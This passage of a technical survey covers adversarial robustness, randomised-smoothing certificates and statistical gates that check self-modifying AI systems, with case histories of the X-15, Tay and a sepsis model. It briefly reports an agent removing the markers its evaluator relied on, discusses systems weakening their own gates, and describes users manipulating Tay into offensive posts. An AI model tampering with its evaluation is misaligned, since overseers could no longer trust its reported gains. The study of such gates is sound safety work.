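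A classifier learned from one example gives each feature a weight that is mostly noise. In ordinary cases the errors from these weights largely cancel out, but an attacker can change each feature so that the errors add up. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. For a photograph with $d = 150{,}000$ pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is nearly 400, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants needed to convert this into a number of photographs. The proof uses only one fixed change per class, so the result also applies to a distribution shift that moves every case in the direction fixed for its class, even without an attacker.

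The extra data is not necessary when features can only be $+1$ or $-1$, a case Schmidt and colleagues also studied. A classifier can then round each feature to the nearer value before using it, which erases any small change, and one example is again enough. They suggest this is why handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, have been much easier to defend than colour photographs.

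Much of the extra data may not need labels either. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into ordinary mistakes and changes of answer under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so a model can learn stability from unlabelled inputs. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one.

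### How large a robust model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related robustness to model size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small constant is smooth, so a slight change to an image cannot change the output much. For a model with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions, they proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms,

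$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model needs only about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples, but a model that small has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof first bounds the probability that one smooth function, chosen before seeing the data, fits random labels. In high dimensions a smooth function is close to its average value almost everywhere, so it rarely matches a label that varies at random. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. Unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, probably none of them fits.

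This argument assumes that the labels are partly random and that the model fits them more closely than a perfect predictor could, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid the requirement. They also assume that smooth functions of the inputs stay close to their averages (isoperimetry) and that the parameters are not extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for a common type of two-layer network, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the limit is necessary for three layers by constructing networks with huge parameters that break the law.

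Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust models of the time. They called the reasoning highly speculative because it required guessing the "effective" dimension of photographs, which is much lower than the number of pixels. A similar estimate for handwritten digits was 1 to 10 million parameters, roughly consistent with the networks Mądry and colleagues had trained, which became robust at about 0.2 to 3 million.

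The law is consistent with the finding that larger vision models resist attacks better, but it gives only a necessary condition. A model can have $nd$ parameters and still be fragile if training doesn't lead it to a smooth solution. Memorising more examples requires more parameters, so a model that grows with its training data need not become smoother.

### Randomised smoothing

All these results concern what is possible in general, whereas a certificate is a guarantee about one particular model and input. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that calculating a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, so it would usually take far too long. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by certifying a modified classifier that is easier to analyse.

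The method starts with any classifier $f$. To classify an image $x$, it makes many copies, adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, and runs $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, \Pr[f(x + \text{noise}) = c]$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance of

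$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so

$$R \approx 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$$

The formula works because altering an image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The share of copies that $f$ assigns to each class can therefore change only gradually, however erratic $f$ may be. With two classes, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. The probability of the original answer then falls from 90% to $\Phi(1.28 - \lVert\delta\rVert/0.5)$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change, and reaches 50% when that size is 0.64. Cohen and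 colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a value that $p_A$ very probably exceeds. It then assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. If that value is 50% or lower, it abstains. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, while an uncertified answer from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

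Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet show the cost of larger guarantees. Each row uses the noise level that worked best for its radius.

| Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

An ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network they used, is about 76% accurate. But the certified figures have the advantage that no attack within the radius can lower them, apart from the small allowance for sampling error, whereas a stronger attack might lower the robust accuracy measured in an attack test.

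### What a certificate leaves uncovered

The radius limits the total change to an image, so for large images it covers only very faint changes to the whole picture. A radius of 0.64 is enough to change one pixel value by 163 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values of an ImageNet photograph, it allows each value to change by less than half a step, while standard attack tests on ImageNet allow four steps. A sticker, a rotation or thick fog usually goes far beyond the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that can certify regions of different shapes, but someone still has to choose the region in advance. For prompt injection, a suitable region is hard even to define, because an attacker can add whole paragraphs.

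A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same under small changes to the input, and that answer may be wrong. In the two-cue example, a model that follows the spurious cue could be perfectly stable under such changes and still be wrong in 40% of deployment cases. The 49% in the table comes from labelled test photographs, so it may not hold for photographs from elsewhere.

Even within the radius, an attacker can force the system to abstain by making the two leading answers almost equally common. Abstaining is safe only if someone or something else can handle the case. If a system issues a million certificates, up to about 1,000 could be false. Each certificate depends on how one version of the classifier responds to noise, so developers have to sample again whenever they update its parameters.

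## Theorems about checking a system that changes itself

A certificate covers one version of a system, so a system that modifies itself needs a new certificate after every change. The theorems in this section concern how much evidence the gate that issues these certificates needs over a long series of changes, and which mistakes no gate can avoid.

### Proof before every change

The strictest possible gate accepts a change only after proving that it will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that works this way. Part of its initial software deals with the world, using any ordinary learning method. The rest searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the known facts about the environment, and a utility function $u$ that adds up future rewards and costs. The search tries to find a new program together with a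 proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the old program and continue searching})$$

Once it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof search. The right-hand side includes the value of every better program that the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function, rather than a small step that might block a larger one.

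A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, and many other proofs would take too long to find. Proofs are easiest when the benefit hardly depends on the outside world, as when a change makes part of the proof search twice as fast. The benefit of changing a learned model usually does depend on the world. For example, whether new parameters will find more tumours depends on what tissue slides from future hospitals look like, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that. Schmidhuber's axioms may include probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof. According to Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the obstacle is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system.

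### How small risks add up

A gate that relies on tests instead of proofs will sometimes accept an update that only looked good by luck. Suppose the chance of this is 1% for each update, independently of the others. Over 100 updates, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and over 500 updates it is more than 99%.

Wu and colleagues therefore set an error budget $\delta$ for the whole life of the system. The $k$-th test may wrongly accept an update with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and these probabilities must add up to no more than $\delta$. The chance of any wrong acceptance is then at most $\delta$, whether or not the errors are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. One suitable schedule is

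$$\alpha_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

which works for an endless series of tests because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. With a total budget of 5%, the first test may use 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. Tests that end in rejection use up their share too.

Stricter tests need more data. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha_k$ gives

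$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

A gate needs about 17,500 fresh cases to estimate one score to within 0.01 at the first update, and 63,500 at the hundredth. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the update number, so the ten-thousandth update needs about 110,000. The first 100 updates still need 5.4 million cases in total. Applying the same bound to the difference between two versions' scores takes four times as many cases, because a difference can range from −1 to 1.

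Other tests can be less demanding. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and compared versions of it on 25,000 randomly drawn images, using a test that counts only the images that exactly one version classifies correctly. The gate accepted the first proposed update, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The second had gained 0.4 points on the data used to select it, but the gain disappeared on the newly drawn images, and the gate rejected it.

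The budget also blocks real improvements. In simulated runs of 40 rounds, a gate that allowed each test a 5% error rate accepted at least one worthless update in 3.4–4.0% of runs. A 5% budget for the whole run reduced this to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were updates with no effect, and the runs with a shared budget ended with less total improvement. In runs this short, the shared budget seems to have done more harm than good. Its guarantee is more valuable in long runs, where separate 5% tests offer no protection.

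Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, reduced the amount of scoring needed by reusing scores from earlier rounds and stopping each round as soon as the evidence was sufficient. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test would raise its error rate, so they used tests that remain valid no matter when the gate stops. In six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, the gate needed an average of 19.4% of the possible scores, and none of its verdicts were wrong. The guarantee covers only performance on the fixed list of tasks.

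Even an accurate gate may be unable to confirm further improvements once an agent's success rate is high. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that accepts a change only if gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh any losses on tasks it used to complete. Suppose the gate tolerates an average change of 5 points on the completed tasks, and its measurements may be off by 2 points in total. For an agent that already succeeds 93.3% of the time, the tolerated change could lower its overall success rate by 4.7 points. Adding the measurement error gives 6.7 points, which is the most the agent could still improve, so the gate can't confirm any further improvement. A second rule in the paper raises this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case.

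### Test data from the wrong distribution

An error budget limits errors from unlucky sampling, but not errors from test cases that no longer resemble deployment. In the two-cue example, an update that switches from the stable cue to the spurious one doubles the error rate in deployment, but it would pass any of these tests no matter how many cases they drew from the training distribution.

Self-modifying systems are especially likely to break this assumption because they help produce the data. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that the updated system can also affect its evaluator and the range of models it considers. Sengupta's design, SEA, freezes the main model and lets only a small added component and the surrounding software change, subject to a gate with a fixed error budget. On 52 programming tasks, its improvement mechanisms raised the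 number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Wu and colleagues point out that no one has proved that the combined system stays safe as it shifts its own data.

A gate can allow for a small shift. Cai and colleagues subtract the total variation distance between successive task distributions from the guaranteed gain. A guaranteed gain of 2 points would remain positive after a shift of 1%, but not after one of 3%. However, total variation is a poor measure of harm, so a harmless shift could also cancel the guarantee.

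### A limit on what the system can become

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied when a system can still learn reliably if it can also change the kinds of model it considers. They call a family of models learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a model nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

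The relevant family is the reachable one, which contains every model the system could arrive at by following its own rules for changing itself. Its capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its models can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues proved that

$$\text{learnable} \iff \text{VC}(\text{reachable family}) \le K \text{ for some finite } K$$

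Their example is a classifier that takes one number between −1 and 1 and answers yes when a polynomial in that number is positive. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign up to $d$ times, so it can fit any labels on $d+1$ points. Suppose the system raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has. Given 20 examples with labels chosen by coin flips, it could reach degree 19 and fit all of them, but it would be wrong half the time on new cases, even though each step had improved its score. A cap on the degree would keep the capacity finite.

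The general proof uses the same idea. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number of examples $m$ there are $2m$ inputs that the reachable models can label in every possible way. A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen. If their labels are random, the system gets half of the unseen ones wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least 25%, even though some model in the family fits all the labels. If the capacity is finite, a large enough sample brings measured error close to true error for every model in the family at once, so choosing the model with the lowest measured error is safe.

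Capping the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A family containing a single model has zero capacity because it can't vary its answers, but a system allowed to move to any such family can reach every possible model.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a gate with two conditions, the Two-Gate rule. (Cai and colleagues use the same name for their rule about gains and losses.) It accepts a new model only if

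$$\hat{R}_V(f_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(f_{\text{old}}) - (2\epsilon_V + \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{new}} \in G, \;\; \text{VC}(G) \le K$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error rate on a separate validation set, $\epsilon_V$ is the largest likely measurement error for any model in $G$, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. The family $G$ must be chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. The margin includes $2\epsilon_V$ because measurement error may make the old model look worse than it is and the new one look better than it is. Every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$ with high probability, so a system that starts at 20% error with $\tau$ set to one percentage point can make at most 20 changes.

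The Hoeffding calculation used fresh cases for each update. This rule can reuse one validation set for every update, but the set must be large enough for the whole family. Ignoring constant factors, the measurement error $\epsilon_V$ is about $\sqrt{K/n}$ for capacity $K$ and $n$ validation cases, so a capacity of 1,000 and an error of 0.01 would require about 10 million cases.

Infinite capacity removes the guarantee, but learning may still succeed in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such worst-case bounds predict. Even with finite capacity, the guarantee can be nearly useless. A system with one gigabyte for its code and parameters can take at most $2^{8\text{ billion}}$ forms, which limits its capacity to 8 billion. By the same rough formula, it would need about 80 trillion validation cases. In practice, it is hard to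 find a cap on capacity that is low enough to help, leaves room for useful changes, and still holds when the system changes several parts of itself together.

The Two-Gate rule also assumes that the system can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or using another gate to check changes to it. The last option leads to a regress, which they note but do not solve. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget where proposed changes can't reach them. These protections matter because an agent can interfere with its own evaluation, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the markers its evaluator relied on.

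### Gates with fixed evidence

A shrinking error budget causes few problems if the gate can gather more data, but it can stop nearly all progress if the evidence for each update is limited. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for an improvement that the gate can measure only through noisy results of +1 or −1, with an average of 0.1. With at most 512 observations per update and a similar 5% budget, even the best possible test would accept the improvement at most 62% of the time on the first attempt, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. They proved that the total number of acceptances in this setting is almost surely finite, even if the system runs forever.

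Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proved a related limit for gates that classify each proposed change as safe or unsafe from a fixed set of features. Suppose the gate sees one number per change. The numbers for safe and unsafe changes follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, with centres $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. The best gate accepts every change above some threshold. If it accepts a share $a$ of unsafe changes, it accepts a share

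$$s = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(a) + \Delta\big)$$

of safe ones, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Moving the threshold lowers both shares or raises both.

Let $B$ be the total risk allowed over $N$ steps, meaning the sum of the values of $a$. Spreading it evenly gives the most accepted changes:

$$N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big)$$

For a million steps with $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, each step is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe change. This puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the centre for unsafe changes and 3.75 above the centre for safe ones. Only 0.0087% of safe changes pass, so the gate accepts about 87 improvements in a million steps. It would accept about 9 in a run of 100 steps, so a run 10,000 times as long yields only about nine times as many improvements.

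These figures describe a best case for the gate, in which every proposal is safe and every safe change is an improvement. A budget of 1 also permits one expected unsafe acceptance if every proposal is unsafe. With a budget of 0.05, the gate would accept about 8 safe changes in a million steps.

Scrivens proved that the expected number of accepted improvements over an endless run is finite if the permitted risk at step $n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. The budget used earlier, which falls as $1/n^2$, meets this condition. With the two bell curves one standard deviation apart and a total risk of 5%, a gate following that schedule would accept fewer than one improvement on average, however long it ran.

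The result does not apply if the features completely separate safe from unsafe changes, and it may not apply if the system chooses from a discrete set of changes. Designers can also avoid the limit by restricting the system in advance to changes they know are safe. If the permitted risk shrinks more slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, a gate can in principle accept infinitely many improvements with finite total risk, though the formula for a fixed number of steps still applies. The limit may not matter much in a short run.

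None of this contradicts the sampling calculation, in which a gate can keep accepting improvements as long as it collects more data. When a gate averages $n$ test results, random variation in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the separation $\Delta$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Raising the separation from 1 to 4.75 takes about 23 times as many test cases. The gate could then accept half of all improvements at a risk of one in a million per step, which raises the total accepted from 87 to 500,000. Scrivens keeps the separation fixed, so the limit is most relevant to harms that more testing would not reveal, such as behaviour that appears only in situations missing from the tests.

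Scrivens proposes replacing classification with verification. Start with parameters $\theta_0$ that have passed a full safety check with a margin $m$, such as the smallest distance a robot keeps from any obstacle. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant, here the most the robot's path can move per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ if

$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{m}{L}$$

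Such a change can't move the path far enough to reach an obstacle, so the gate never accepts an unsafe change in the situations covered by the check. The gate doesn't need to estimate probabilities, because it rejects any change outside the region where the proof holds.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested both kinds of gate on a small simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. All 18 classifiers either kept accepting unsafe changes or rejected nearly everything. The verification gate accepted 500 tiny changes in a row, none of them unsafe. But in a separate test that searched for better parameters, the controller had nearly reached the edge of the verified region after its performance improved by only about 3%. The system can go further by running the full safety check again and starting a new region. In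 a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, it did this 42 times in 200 training steps, and the researcher detected no safety violations. However, the Lipschitz constant in that test was an estimate, and the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. The method also moves much of the difficulty into the full safety check, which covers a fixed list of situations.

### A program that does the opposite of what the gate predicts

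An automatic gate can't judge every possible change correctly, even with unlimited data and full access to the code. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a diagonal argument, in which a program does the opposite of whatever a proposed method predicts.

The theorems model each version of a system as a program with a simple score. A program $p$ has $J(p) = 1$ if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. A gate $V(p,q)$ takes the old program $p$ and the new program $q$, always stops, and outputs accept or reject. Ideally, it would accept every improvement and nothing else.

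Suppose such a gate exists, and let the old program $p$ simply output 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now build a new program $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$ and then does the following:

$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q \end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$, so it has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If it rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$, so it has rejected a real improvement. Either way the gate is wrong, so no perfect gate exists. The program $q$ has to contain a description of itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

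The result is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the old version is fixed, "scores higher than the old version" is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Their proof also gives an explicit program on which a given gate fails, and they extend the argument to the seemingly easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one. No automatic procedure can always do this, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

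Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a gate used coin flips and was wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code may stop an attacker from building $q$, but a program on which the gate fails still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

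A gate can still avoid ever accepting a bad change. The Gödel machine does this, if its axioms are correct, by accepting only changes it can prove are improvements. But for the score used here, any such gate must miss infinitely many improvements. The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible programs, so it doesn't show how often a gate would fail on the changes a real system proposes.

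### Time limits and a misleading score

The guarantees return if the gate has to check only limited behaviour. Suppose it receives a fixed number of proposals and a program succeeds only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The gate can then run every proposal for $T$ steps and select one that scores higher than the old version. The contradictory program is no longer a problem because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. Schmidhuber had made a similar point in reply to Rice's theorem, arguing that a real machine faces only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

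However, the gate now guarantees improvement only in the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise with every update while the true score falls. In a ten-task version of their example, the first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count toward the time-limited score. Each update speeds up one slow solution enough to count and breaks another.

| Updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
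|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate measures the score correctly, and the example involves no attacker, sampling error or distribution shift. The loss goes undetected only because slow successes and failures both score zero. An error budget would not help, since every update improves the measured score.

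Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. In this example, that would reveal the loss once the limit was long enough to count the slow solutions. They do not establish how quickly such losses can grow when the system adapts its proposals to the schedule of longer checks.

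## What deployed systems have shown

Theorems and laboratory tests show how systems can fail, but records of real use are the only evidence of how often this happens and how much harm results. These records are patchy. They are best in medicine and transport, where people track outcomes, and worst for deliberate attacks.

### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Its control system had a setting called the gain, which determined how far the control surfaces moved in response to a given motion of the aircraft. Control surfaces have less effect in thin air, so the gain has to be higher at altitude. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gain. On the third, a controller called the MH-96 adjusted it during flight. The MH-96 was therefore a simple adaptive system, which changed a few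 parameters by a fixed rule.

The X-15's adaptive controller improved the aircraft's handling, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*. But an X-15 with this controller broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

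Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an experiment on the wingtip that nobody had tested for flight conditions. A minute after launch, the experiment's motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of two of his stabilising systems, while the flight controller kept telling him he was on course. The nose drifted to the right. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he probably read it as if it were in the usual one. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

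The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later its adaptive controller, the MH-96, went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself because each correction overshoots and prompts another. The controller drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain.

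Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control but apparently forgot. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the accident to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", which gives the controller a larger role than Barshi and colleagues' reconstruction supports.

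The 64 earlier flights were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. If the chance of losing the aircraft had been 4.6% on every flight, there would still have been a 5% chance of 64 flights without a loss. The flights also could not show how the controller would behave during an electrical fault that had not occurred on any of them. The adaptive controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket nevertheless borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

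### When the machine differs from the model

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller would stay stable if the machine under control had the form the designer assumed. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined cases where the machine has a different form. Real machines respond at high frequencies in ways the designer's model leaves out, and small disturbances, such as electrical hum, always reach their sensors.

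These controllers compare the machine's output with that of an ideal model and adjust themselves to reduce the difference. Write $e(t)$ for the difference, $w(t)$ for a signal the controller uses, such as the measured output, and $k(t)$ for the parameter that multiplies this signal. Leaving out signs and constant factors, the parameter changes at the rate

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = w(t)\,e(t)$$

Suppose a steady oscillation of frequency $\omega$ disturbs the sensor. It enters both signals, so that $w(t) = b + c \sin \omega t$ and $e(t) = a \sin(\omega t + \varphi)$. The product of the two does not average out to zero unless the oscillations are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. The parameter therefore drifts:

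$$k(t) \approx k(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a c \cos(\varphi)\; t$$

The drift continues as long as the disturbance does and eventually makes the controller unstable. Because $a$ and $c$ both grow with the disturbance, halving the disturbance left in the output makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

Rohrs and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. They gave the controller a constant command and added an oscillating disturbance a quarter as large. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the feedback parameter kept drifting until the system became unstable. A large enough constant disturbance had the same effect even when the command was zero. The system also failed when the command itself oscillated at about 2.6 cycles per second, because the machine's response then lagged by half a cycle and each correction reinforced the error. A slightly larger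 command at half that frequency did not destabilize the system.

A disturbance cannot make a stable, fixed linear controller unstable. In these simulations, adaptation caused the failure, and someone watching only the output would have had little warning. Press and colleagues' image classifiers behaved similarly, gaining accuracy at first and collapsing much later.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. This was fair for those algorithms but too pessimistic about adaptive control in general. Part of the problem is that a constant command contains too little information to determine two parameters, so a disturbance can push them through many settings that fit the command equally well. Designers can pause adaptation when the data is uninformative, or supply a more varied signal. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has since flight-tested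 what Edwards Air Force Base calls a much more robust adaptive controller. Guarantees still depend on assumptions about the machine. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes practically meaningful stability margins as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear systems whose internal state the controller can measure.

### What is known about Tay

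Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company took Tay offline within a day because users had got it to post racist and other offensive messages. People often cite Tay as the standard example of poisoning, but there is little public evidence about how it learned.

Microsoft's launch material, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, described Tay as built from filtered public data and material written by staff, including improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter with conversation. The closest thing to a technical account is the *Case studies page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft released with the research organisation MITRE and other partners (*Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you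 think*, 2020). According to that page, Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data, and users coordinated to exploit this.

"Training data" could mean that Tay's parameters changed within hours, or only that Tay stored and reused phrases. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) describes the second, a system that recorded users' text, cut it up and reassembled it in replies and tweets. According to the article, this may not deserve to be called learning. Tay would still be an adaptive system as defined here, because the stored text persisted and affected what other people saw.

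Some of Tay's worst messages may have involved no learning. A 2016 press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found that users produced many of them, but not all, by telling Tay to "repeat after me". Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that it is not publicly known whether this ability was built in or learned. A later copy of the case record on PromptRiskDB links copying to learning by describing the repeat function as a way to skew Tay's data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, did not say what the vulnerability was.

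Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers can quickly take over a system that reuses their input, but weak evidence about poisoning a model's parameters. Tay also faced a distribution shift. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with a small group of users, but those users evidently did not behave like the people who attacked it on Twitter. Most remedies commentators proposed at the time, such as limiting what Tay could learn from any one user or keeping newly learned material out of public posts, would now count as gates.

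### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Frozen models are better documented, especially in hospitals. Epic, an electronic health records supplier, provides a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

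They measured how well the model ranks patients by risk. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.63. (MedCity News (2021) presents this figure as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is a different quantity.)

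Patient Safety Solutions reports that, across more than 38,000 hospital stays, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold studied and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. It raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, which is consistent with a sepsis rate of about 7%. At that rate, out of 1,000 patients, the model would flag 23 of the 70 with sepsis and 158 of the 930 without it. Only about one alert in eight would be correct, and staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts. Wong told MedCity News that the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

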